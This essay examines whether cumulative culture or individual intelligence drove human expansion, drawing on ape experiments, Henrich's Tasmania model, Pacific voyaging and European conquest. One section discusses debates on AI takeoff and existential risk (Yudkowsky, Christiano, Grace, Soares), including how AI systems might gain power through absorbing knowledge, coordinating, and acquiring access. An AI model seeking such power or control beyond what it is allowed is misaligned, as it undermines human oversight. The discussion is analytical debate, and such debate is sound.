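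Women in Fiji avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding, which reduces their risk of fish poisoning. They mostly learn these taboos from women with high standing. Researchers have asked the women to explain the taboos, and according to Boyd and colleagues, they agree on what to avoid but give quite different reasons. This is good evidence that a useful practice can persist without a shared understanding of it, though somebody may still have started a taboo by noticing that a particular fish made a pregnant woman ill.

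The evidence for a third example is weaker. Boyd and colleagues suggest that chilli peppers protected people in the Americas from germs in meat without their knowing, but a 2021 comparison of cuisines worldwide found little evidence that people in hot countries eat spicy food because it reduces infection.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If copying matters more than reasoning, young children should differ from apes more in how they learn from others than in how they deal with objects. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each child or ape did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

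Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as working out from a rattle which cup hides a reward, and six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. In the social learning task, an experimenter solved a problem with no obvious solution, and then the child or ape had a turn. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the most revealing tasks.

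| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

In a study by Herrmann and colleagues, children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks overall, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. The researchers conclude that people have special skills for learning from others, not simply more general intelligence than apes, and that they use these skills to learn everything else.

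The figures exaggerate the contrast. A child or ape could get the right answer by guessing in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones, and guessing raises everyone's score, which makes real differences look smaller. The children also beat both apes on three of the four tasks about causes, and lost only on the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example, which would fit Tooby and DeVore's account.

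Another objection is that humans designed the tests and gave the demonstrations. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a demonstrator of their own species, and that the apes were bolder than the children during testing. A more serious limit is that the children were only two, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Two-year-olds are too young to be expected to invent something like a harpoon, so the results show how children start to learn but don't measure how much adult reasoning contributes later. Skill at social tasks also can't be sufficient for culture, because dogs do better than chimpanzees on some of them and have never built up a technology.

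In other experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps. Children copy those steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and so open the box more efficiently. Although copying every step is inefficient with the box, it is useful when preparing manioc. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* describes competing explanations of this habit. One is that children look for what an adult means to communicate, and another is that infants are born ready to trust information that comes with signals such as a direct gaze.

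### A wheel that got faster

In a French laboratory, a team that included Boyd tested whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it any better. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements.

Two things determine the wheel's speed. It picks up speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, which gives it a lower moment of inertia. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. These conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

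The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Random guessing would give about 3.3 correct answers.

On average, the first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds to cover the track, and the fifth students' took about 25. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23. But the average score for understanding went from 4.6 to 4.5. In another fourteen chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next one. The wheels improved at much the same rate. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 18 were irrelevant and only six covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood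 that principle better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

Critics dispute whether the test measured understanding properly. Comparing pictures of wheels takes knowledge that a person can apply to unfamiliar examples, so someone with a good feel for the wheel on the track could still fail. The experimenters noted that students didn't place the weights at random and had fairly good intuitions about where to put them. In 2021 the psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues reported a partial replication in which understanding did increase along with speed. Supporters of the cultural niche can reply that they never claimed understanding can't grow, only that improvement doesn't depend on it. The two studies found different results, so this remains uncertain.

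The experiment also had no group of people who made all twenty-five attempts alone, so it doesn't show that a chain does better than one persistent person. Each session lasted about twenty minutes, whereas a bowmaker has years to learn how bows behave. Boyd and two other researchers later questioned Hadza men in Tanzania, who make and use bows throughout their lives, and found that the men understood some but not all of the mechanics. Most people's knowledge of their tools is probably closer to this than to complete understanding or blind copying.

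### Choosing what to copy

Hunters clearly reason. The tracking expert Louis Liebenberg describes how trackers in the Kalahari work out from a few marks what an animal was doing and where it is likely to go. They can't simply copy the answer from others, because every trail is different. But they also spend years learning from better trackers. Pinker cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men don't produce as much food as they eat until they are about 18, and that their production peaks at 32. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* argues that most learning mixes trial and error with help from others, and that trial and error works best when a society provides guided practice.

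Copying takes judgement as well. Boyd and colleagues suggest that complex tools can evolve even if people have only enough intelligence to tell more successful teachers from less successful ones. That can be hard in practice, because a hunter may owe his success to his bow, his eyesight or a lucky season, and someone who copies him has to decide what to copy and when to stop. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of middling ability, because agents that are too limited do nothing worth copying and very capable ones hardly need to copy.

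Boyd and colleagues can accept this, because copying wrong things along with right ones only slows improvement, as long as the right ones spread slightly more often. A population can then produce a tool that none of its members could have designed, although each of them used some judgement. For a habitat as harsh as the Arctic, this process explains the evidence better than individual reasoning does. Reasoning better explains the adjustments people make to what they have inherited, such as the knot in the vine.

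The Inuit of West Greenland combined working things out with inheriting know-how when they learned to shoot from kayaks in the nineteenth century. A kayak veered off course while the hunter was picking up his gun and aiming. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his, which didn't help. He then copied the rudders of European ships by fixing a partly submerged board to the stern, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters imitated him anyway. They made the boards badly and were so embarrassed that they hid them below the waterline, where the boards turned out to keep the kayak steady. Over the next fifty years, other hunters turned the hidden board into a proper keel.

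## Is accumulated culture itself a product of intelligence?

Many hunters contributed to the design of the Greenlanders' keel, and all of them were human. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, possibly millions, without building anything like a kayak. Someone who credits intelligence with the human expansion can therefore accept that people relied on inherited know-how, but argue that only an intelligent species could have accumulated so much of it.

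Evidence from apes raised by people supports this reply. In 1947 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes took a newborn chimpanzee named Viki into their home in Florida and raised her like a child. After years of speech training she could say about four words. Other apes later learned more than a hundred signs or symbols, so Viki probably struggled partly because she had poor control of her voice. But no ape raised by people has come close to learning what an ordinary ten-year-old knows.

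Viki was surrounded by human culture but couldn't absorb it, so something about human brains is clearly necessary. But she may mainly have lacked the human talent for learning from others, rather than the ability to solve new problems. Cultural accumulation may also depend on factors outside the brain, such as whether people let strangers watch them work.

### Copying, teaching and tolerance

If everyone who learns to build a boat picks up 90 per cent of the teacher's technique and adds nothing, about 35 per cent is left after ten generations (0.9^10). Many researchers therefore think that culture can accumulate only if people copy accurately. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory research, reports that volunteers making things such as paper planes, hand-axes and baskets are more likely to improve them from one "generation" to the next if they can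 use teaching or language.

Accurate copying matters less when the task is easy to understand. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture*, simple designs may improve without it, since a learner can see how they work. Copying also has to be selective. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people only ever copied the majority, a better arrowhead would never spread, because at first only its inventor would use it. As knowledge accumulates, each generation also has to spend more effort learning it before adding anything, which *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* treats as a limit on further growth.

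Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that other species also accumulate culture and copy it accurately. Humpback whales pass songs between groups, and the songs grow more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman think the difference is that other species' cultures reach a limit, whereas human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop", as Morgan says in a SciTechDaily article. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already connected open-endedness to the question of what makes human culture distinctive.

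Open-endedness describes the difference but doesn't explain it. Morgan has suggested that other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals. If so, intelligence would again be part of the explanation. The evidence that human technology grows steadily more complex is also weaker than one might expect. *Complexity and technological evolution* examines two studies that researchers cite as evidence of this growth. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other traced how inventors built on earlier devices, but neither shows that technology became more complex.

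Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that chimpanzees' social life limits their culture more than their minds do. Low-ranking chimpanzees can rarely watch a skilled dominant one up close. They learn to soak up water with moss partly by picking up sponges that others have dropped, a method that would hardly work for learning to make a harpoon. Yet juveniles whose mothers let them watch closely imitate infant care, using stones as dolls. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, often to live with non-relatives.

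Tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because bonobos get on better with their neighbours than chimpanzees do but use tools less. Migliano and Vinicius attribute bonobos' lower tool use to the hierarchies they still have. But the chimpanzees in Herrmann's experiments learned little even from a human demonstrator, who was no threat to their rank. Migliano and Vinicius could answer that our ancestors evolved better copying only after they had begun to live in more tolerant groups, and that chimpanzees acquired neither the tolerance nor the copying. In that case, the change in social life preceded the changes in the brain.

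### Sharing a secret

*From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) points out that inventors may hoard what they know, because imitators can benefit from an invention without doing the work. A boatbuilder who hides his methods keeps his advantage over his neighbours, but they can't build on his design after he dies. The study models three ways sharing could evolve anyway: people share with relatives, they choose partners who share in return, or groups that share outcompete groups that don't.

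The archaeologist Curtis Marean gave cooperation a much larger role in a 2015 *Scientific American* article, arguing that *Homo sapiens* spread across the world because of an inherited readiness to cooperate with unrelated people, combined with projectile weapons. He proposed that this readiness evolved when groups in southern Africa competed for shellfish beds rich enough to be worth defending together. This account is plausible, but a readiness to cooperate leaves few direct traces, so archaeologists have to infer it from evidence such as trade goods.

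How cultural accumulation began is also a puzzle. *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* (Denton, Ram and Feldman, 2023) extends a model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1996 to examine why such a useful ability is so rare. Boyd and Richerson had noticed that the first animal able to learn complicated techniques from others would find none to learn. It would have to feed a larger brain for little benefit, so selection wouldn't favour the ability. According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), Denton and colleagues' results suggest several barriers of this general kind. The ability may therefore have been useful in some other way at first, perhaps by helping our ancestors guess what their companions were about to do.

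Even if culture is a product of intelligence, it probably also contributed to that intelligence. Once there was something worth learning, selection could favour better learners, and culture could help produce larger brains. Cooking is a likely example. Cooked food yields more energy, which a large brain needs, and hominins controlled fire at least 780,000 years ago, when their brains were still smaller than ours.

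### Copying the best net-maker

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, asked what happens to a skill if people's brains stay the same but their numbers change. In his model, each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one, such as the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than she was, because some of her technique is hard to see or remember. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

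Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

z̄ is the average skill, N is the number of people learning it, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which comes from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) that Henrich uses to model the copies.

The formula is the gain from choosing the best teacher minus the average loss in copying her. With this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, which is the gain. The most common result of copying her is a skill α below hers, but the curve has a longer upper tail, so the average loss is only α − εβ.

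A skill holds steady when the two sides balance, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If it is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With fewer learners, the skill declines until people are left with something easier to copy. The table gives the change per generation in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
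|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, a skill of difficulty 7 still improves, but more slowly. A skill of difficulty 8 goes from improving to declining, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, but α depends on the learner as well as on the net. A species that copies badly has a larger α for the same task. If α/β were 15 for chimpanzees, a number chosen only for illustration, a population would need about 1.8 million learners to maintain the skill, several times the number of chimpanzees alive. Intelligence can therefore have a large effect in the model, since reducing α by one β helps a skill as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7.

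### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise a given skill, which gives about 800 learners. The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 km away across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

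The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians themselves once had more tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. But their stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, which fits the model if stone tools were easier to copy.

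Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons, since seals were a richer food and grease may have kept out the cold better than clothes. Henrich replies that people in similar places made different choices. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania and has much the same kinds of food. Its people had fishing nets, harpoons, sewn canoes and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and traded with larger groups to the north.

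*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects this account of Tasmania. It argues that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped, Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined ochre and built bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude. Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have fished, because the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether they fished, but if they never did, the absence of fishing is weaker evidence for a theory of loss.

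Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn from the best person available, since children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated this objection. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the critical number of learners stays the same. But if people copy only their parents, p is zero and population size has no effect. Population size also has no effect in Vaesen's simulations when people copy whatever is most common. And a population that loses its most gifted learners can compensate by practising more, which the model does not include.

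### Counting fish-hooks in the Pacific

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether population size affected the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the relationship is loose. Yap had 43 kinds for about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for about 8,000.

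Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 small food-producing societies found that population size mattered, but the other six didn't. In four of those six, only environmental risk, such as the danger of starving if a hunt fails, was associated with more complex toolkits. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, and neither of the first two studies tested whether specialisation explained the result.

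Henrich, Boyd and several colleagues replied later in 2016 that N stands for the number of people who learn from one another. A census of one hunter-gatherer group is a poor measure of N because it leaves out the neighbours the group trades with and marries. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which larger groups improved their designs more. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can attribute an unexpectedly rich toolkit to unrecorded contacts. The experiments show that group size can affect how much designs improve, but they don't show that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

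Contact between groups may matter as much as population size. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulated populations in which people invent, forget and combine tools. A single population of 50 levelled off at about 40,000 tools, but the same population split into two isolated halves had only about 8,000. These totals are unrealistically high because the simulation treats every combination of major inventions as useful. When one person occasionally moved between the halves, the newcomer's tools combined with the local ones and set off a burst of invention, which then faded. Frequent moves kept the number of tools permanently higher. If some inventions also increased the food supply, the population grew and invented even faster. These results make it more plausible that contact between groups helped people in Africa spread into new habitats, as Manica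 suggests, but they aren't evidence that this happened.

The dispute about population size remains unresolved, but neither side explains the differences between toolkits by differences in intelligence. Henrich attributes them to population size and contact, while Vaesen and colleagues point to factors such as risk and specialisation. If people with the same brains can have two dozen tools or several hundred, brains don't explain the difference, though they could still be necessary for every toolkit, as oxygen is for every fire.

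### From apes to humans

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that natural selection improved hominin brains over a few million years without needing ever greater effort for each improvement. Brains grew about threefold between early hominins and modern people and kept the same basic design, yet hominins went from making stone tools to visiting the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that modest improvements in a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that this could also be true of AI.

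In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution was hardly selecting for technology until late in this history. A chimpanzee's ancestors left more offspring by finding fruit and managing rivals. Because selection had done little to improve the abilities behind science and culture, small changes could improve them enormously. Similarly, a carpenter who has only made tables may improve greatly in his first month of building boats, unlike someone who has built them for thirty years. Christiano expects AI's abilities to grow more continuously, like the experienced boatbuilder's, because developers work hard on whatever makes their systems useful at each stage.

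Christiano objects to the forecast, but he and Yudkowsky largely agree on the history, since both think a fairly small change in brains made a large difference to what hominins could do. But if that change were the whole cause, it would be hard to explain why hominins with modern-sized brains took so long to spread permanently beyond Africa, and even longer to develop writing and metalworking. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that this delay was short in evolutionary terms, so the jump was still sudden compared with everything before it. But most of the increase in power came after brains had stopped growing, which leaves culture to explain much of it.

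### Alice in the Stone Age

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who came between them, and he also has banks and the Internet to help him coordinate with others. Grace adds that geniuses live much like everyone else in their own society.

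The comparison is between people in different cultures, so it can only show that culture matters. Testing what brains contribute would require putting another species in the same culture, for example by putting Viki in Bob's kitchen. She would open the fridge, but she wouldn't order anything from overseas. Alice as an adult might also struggle there at first, but if she had grown up in Bob's neighbourhood, she would probably outdo him. Grace's example is therefore good evidence against the claim that a clever individual is powerful without a society, but it doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant to the species.

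Grace sensibly concludes from this that if a hundred thousand people can build a new weapon in a few years, one machine slightly cleverer than a person shouldn't be able to build a better one alone. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took years after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it. According to Grace, someone twice as clever mostly gets a larger share of the technology everyone else has. What an AI can do would also depend on what people let it own, sign and control.

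She concedes, however, that AI systems can probably outdo people easily at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, they could be in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests, because they would excel at the things that made people powerful.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to this part of Grace's essay on Twitter that ribosomes prove that there are superpowers limited only by thinking. Ribosomes are tiny structures that assemble proteins in living cells, so machines on that scale are physically possible, and Soares evidently believes that people haven't built their own mainly because nobody has worked out the design. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that human technology is near its limits. But ribosomes came from natural selection, without any thinking, and Soares's reply doesn't show that a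 single mind could reach such a design without laboratories and colleagues. It also doesn't challenge Grace's account of human history.

Grace wrote three months before the release of ChatGPT. Since then, developers have trained language models on a large part of the public written record, and a single model can answer detailed questions about medicine, law and engineering. Her guess about absorbing written knowledge now looks right. Text is a poorer guide to skills that people rarely describe, such as how hard to press when scraping a hide. Developers also let AI systems use computers and work for hours without supervision, so the systems already have some of the access that Grace thought people might withhold.

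These systems are unusual learners in terms of Henrich's formula, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, which makes α and β both zero. No skill is lost however few copies there are, so there is no critical population. Exact copying also brings no improvement, so new skills have to come from further training or from what the copies discover and record.

### Taking away one thing at a time

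To find out which of these things human expansion depended on, we can imagine changing one feature of our ancestors and keeping the rest the same. The answers in the table are informed guesses, because we can't run the experiment.

| Change to our ancestors | Would they have spread across warm parts of Africa and Asia? | Would they have settled the Arctic, Australia and the Americas? |
|---|---|---|
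| Brains stay as small as a chimpanzee's | Doubtful, since even the hominins at Dmanisi had larger ones | Almost certainly not |
| People solve problems as well as we do but copy no better than chimpanzees | Probably | Almost certainly not, because nobody could work out Arctic clothing and hunting alone |
| People have no language | Probably, since *Homo erectus* may have had little or none | Unlikely |
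| People avoid or attack strangers as chimpanzees do | Probably | Unlikely, because skills and marriage partners would seldom pass between groups |
| Women give birth only every five or six years, like chimpanzees | Very slowly, if at all | Very slowly, if at all |
| Nobody is cleverer than the average person today | Yes | Probably, but later |

Several of these changes would probably have stopped the expansion by themselves. Small brains are one of them, so people who explain the expansion by intelligence are right that it was necessary. But by the same test, copying, language, tolerance and a high enough birth rate also look necessary, so the test can't show that intelligence was the main cause. The last row suggests that exceptional individuals mattered much less than what ordinary people could learn.

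Smaller changes are more informative, because a population can sometimes make up for them. Suppose our ancestors had been 10 per cent worse at copying a skill of difficulty 7, so that α/β rose to 7.7. In Henrich's model, they would have needed about 1,240 learners instead of 616 to keep the skill. A large, well-connected population in Africa might have had that many, but a few hundred people at the edge of the Arctic would have needed regular visits from neighbours who still knew how to sew a parka.

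## What drove expansions in recorded history, from the Pacific islands to the Moon?

Archaeologists can work out roughly how the first people in the Arctic kept warm, but not why they went there. Later expansions left better evidence of people's motives, so we can ask separately what made each expansion possible and what prompted it. For the Moon landing, we even have a tape recording of the president explaining why he was paying for it.

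### Farmers and their children

Farming began in south-western Asia more than 11,000 years ago and reached Britain and southern Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago. DNA from ancient skeletons suggests that it spread mostly because farmers migrated, rather than because hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours. The first farmers of central Europe descended mainly from people who had farmed in what is now Turkey.

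Farmers spread because they had more children. Mothers in mobile hunter-gatherer groups often have about four years between births, since they breastfeed for a long time and have to carry small children whenever the group moves. Farmers stayed in one place and could wean babies on porridge, so births came closer together. If each couple raises 2.2 children who become parents, instead of 2, the population grows by 10 per cent a generation and is 45 times as large after forty generations, or about a thousand years. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found signs of such growth in cemeteries, where the proportion of children and teenagers rises after farming arrives.

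A son who needed land could clear some just beyond his parents' fields. That was enough to produce a front like Fisher's, without anyone intending to settle all of Europe. Farmers didn't live better than hunter-gatherers, and many were shorter and had worse teeth, but farming fed more people per square kilometre. Their advance also stopped for long periods. Farmers had reached the plains of northern Germany and Poland by about 5000 BC, but they took roughly another thousand years to enter Scandinavia, perhaps because their crops grew badly there and many hunter-gatherers already lived along the coasts.

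### Eighteen centuries without a new island

About 3,000 years ago, people sailed east from the islands near New Guinea and settled Vanuatu, Fiji, Tonga and Samoa within a few centuries. They then went no further for about 1,800 years. Around AD 1000 their descendants reached the Society Islands, which include Tahiti. By about 1300 they had also settled Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand, which lie some 7,000 km from one another.

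One explanation for the pause is the wind. The trade winds in this part of the Pacific blow mainly from the east, so a canoe leaving Samoa for Tahiti had to sail against them or wait for a spell of westerlies. Climate researchers have found signs that helpful winds were more common in some decades of the later expansion. The archaeologist Geoffrey Irwin argues that sailing against the usual wind was also a safe way to explore, because a crew that found nothing could sail home with the wind behind them. Better boats may also have mattered if sailors developed the large double-hulled canoe during the pause, but no canoe from that time survives to show whether they did. Many of the atolls east of Samoa were under water until the sea fell, so earlier crews would have had fewer places to stop.

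The archaeologist Peter Bellwood suggested that the prestige of founding a settlement helped drive the whole expansion. In many Polynesian societies a chief's eldest son inherited his rank, while a younger brother could gain equal standing by founding a settlement of his own. This could explain who left, but it doesn't explain the pause. Linguists trace separate words for older and younger siblings back to before the pause, so younger brothers probably had a reason to leave during the centuries when nobody went east. Winds, boats and sea level did change, which makes them better candidates for explaining the pause.

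The highly skilled sailors who found Hawaii steered by stars and swells and watched for birds that return to land at night. But their ancestors in Samoa, some seventy generations earlier, had descended from equally daring navigators. There is no sign that people became less intelligent when they stopped exploring or more intelligent when they set out again.

### A fleet without a successor

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean. The first carried about 27,000 men, while Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with about ninety. Zheng He's fleets visited India, Arabia and East Africa.

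The Yongle emperor, who sent them, had taken the throne from his nephew in a civil war. He wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him, and the fleets brought back their envoys and gifts. Zheng He fought when local rulers resisted, but he founded no lasting colonies. After the emperor died in 1424, his successor stopped the voyages, though a later emperor allowed one more. Court officials disliked the expense, and the Mongols in the north were a more urgent worry.

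The Ming voyages clearly stopped for lack of a motive, since China still had the shipyards, crews and money to continue them. The court's decision ended only the official expeditions. Chinese merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally, because they could profit there.

Jared Diamond points out in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that one court could end the voyages because it governed all of China. Columbus, by contrast, could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

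### How Europeans came to control most of the land

Diamond looks much further back to explain why Europeans conquered the Americas rather than the other way round. He argues that Eurasia had more wild species that people could domesticate. By his count, people domesticated fourteen species of large mammal before modern times. Thirteen came from Eurasia and North Africa, and the other, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca, came from the Americas. Eurasia also runs mainly from east to west, so crops could spread a long way through places with similar seasons. More food supported denser populations, in which some people could spend their time making steel or keeping records.

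Dense populations living near livestock also had more infectious diseases, and survivors often became immune. In the 1970s, the historian Alfred Crosby had made disease central to his account of conquest. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, during Hernán Cortés's war against the Aztecs, and killed their new emperor and much of the capital's population. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside Cortés, so disease alone doesn't explain his victory. But over the next 150 years the population of the Americas may have fallen by around 90 per cent, with war and forced labour adding to the deaths from disease.

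In tropical Africa, disease worked against the Europeans. Malaria and yellow fever killed so many that in 1870 Europeans still controlled only about a tenth of the continent. They took most of the rest within forty years, after they had quinine against malaria and much better guns. If some general superiority explained European success, it is hard to see why it failed for four centuries wherever there was malaria.

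Diamond's argument explains the advantage of Eurasia better than that of Europe, since China had the same kinds of animals and crops. The economic historian Philip Hoffman took up this problem in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He attributes the difference to the way European rulers competed in war. In a simple version of his model, two rulers fight over a prize worth P, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their total military spending. If spending one unit costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, including the political trouble of raising taxes, they will together spend

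Z = P/(c₁ + c₂)

In Hoffman's model, two rulers competing for a prize of 100, with costs of 1 each, spend 25 apiece. If taxes are twice as hard to raise, they spend half as much. The prize can be land, glory or a victory for the faith. Hoffman assumes that rulers who spend more on guns and warships also learn more about how to improve them, so weapons improve fastest where prizes are large, taxes are easy to raise and war is frequent.

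European rulers fought one another constantly with gunpowder weapons. China was usually united, and its main enemies were steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were less useful. Japanese armies were among the world's best with firearms in the late sixteenth century, but progress slowed after the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars. Hoffman's model is plausible because it can explain a slowdown as well as an advance. It does less to explain why Europe stayed divided, which he attributes to its political history.

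### What a claim about intelligence would need

Diamond, Crosby and Hoffman emphasise different causes, but none of their explanations requires Europeans to have been more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Diamond explicitly rejects that idea. The timing is also evidence against it. In AD 1000 western Europe was poorer and less technically advanced than China. Five or six centuries is too short for inherited ability to reverse such a ranking, though institutions and weapons can change several times in that period.

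To show that intelligence made the difference, a researcher would first have to measure how well each people solved new problems, without treating conquest as evidence of intelligence. No one was tested in 1500, and modern test scores are a poor substitute because they depend on schooling and health. In many countries average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The researcher would also have to show that the difference in intelligence existed before the expansion, since conquerors can afford more schools afterwards. Finally, the difference would have to predict who expanded even among peoples with similar crops, diseases and wars. No existing study comes close to meeting these conditions.

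### A contest America could win

The Moon landing is a better example of intelligence as a means of expansion. It required new mathematics, new materials and the work of some 400,000 people. The motive is also unusually well documented, because the people who made the decision left memos.

In April 1961 the Soviet Union was winning the part of the space race that the public noticed. Arnold (2022), in *We Choose to Go to the Moon*, lists its firsts: a satellite, an animal in orbit, a probe that hit the Moon and, on 12 April, a human in space, Yuri Gagarin. The United States had made the most important scientific discovery, the radiation belts around the Earth, and led in communication and navigation satellites, but this did little for its reputation abroad.

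When Gagarin flew, President John F. Kennedy had been in office for less than three months and had shown little interest in sending people into space. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had reported that it cost too much and taught scientists little that robots couldn't. The budget office had refused NASA's March request for more money for its Moon plans, according to Garber's article *Multiple Means to an End*. After the flight, Kennedy told his advisers that nothing was more important than catching up. Less than a week later, Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and were defeated within three days.

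On 20 April, the day after that defeat, Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), he asked whether America could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, or whether any other space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He didn't ask what scientists most wanted to know or where people might one day live.

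The German-born rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered in a 1961 letter, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*. The table gives his view of the possible contests.

| Contest | American chance of winning, according to von Braun |
|---|---|
| A laboratory in orbit with people on board | Not good |
| Landing a radio transmitter on the Moon | Sporting |
| Flying a crew around the Moon | Sporting |
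| Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it back | Excellent |

America had its best chance of beating the Soviets in the hardest contest, landing a crew on the Moon. The Soviets already had a rocket that could put 14,000 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes) into orbit, enough for a small laboratory. But a crewed landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. Both would have to develop one almost from nothing, and America had more industry to do it with. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's answers to the same questions, Dryden gave 1967 as a possible date for the first attempt.

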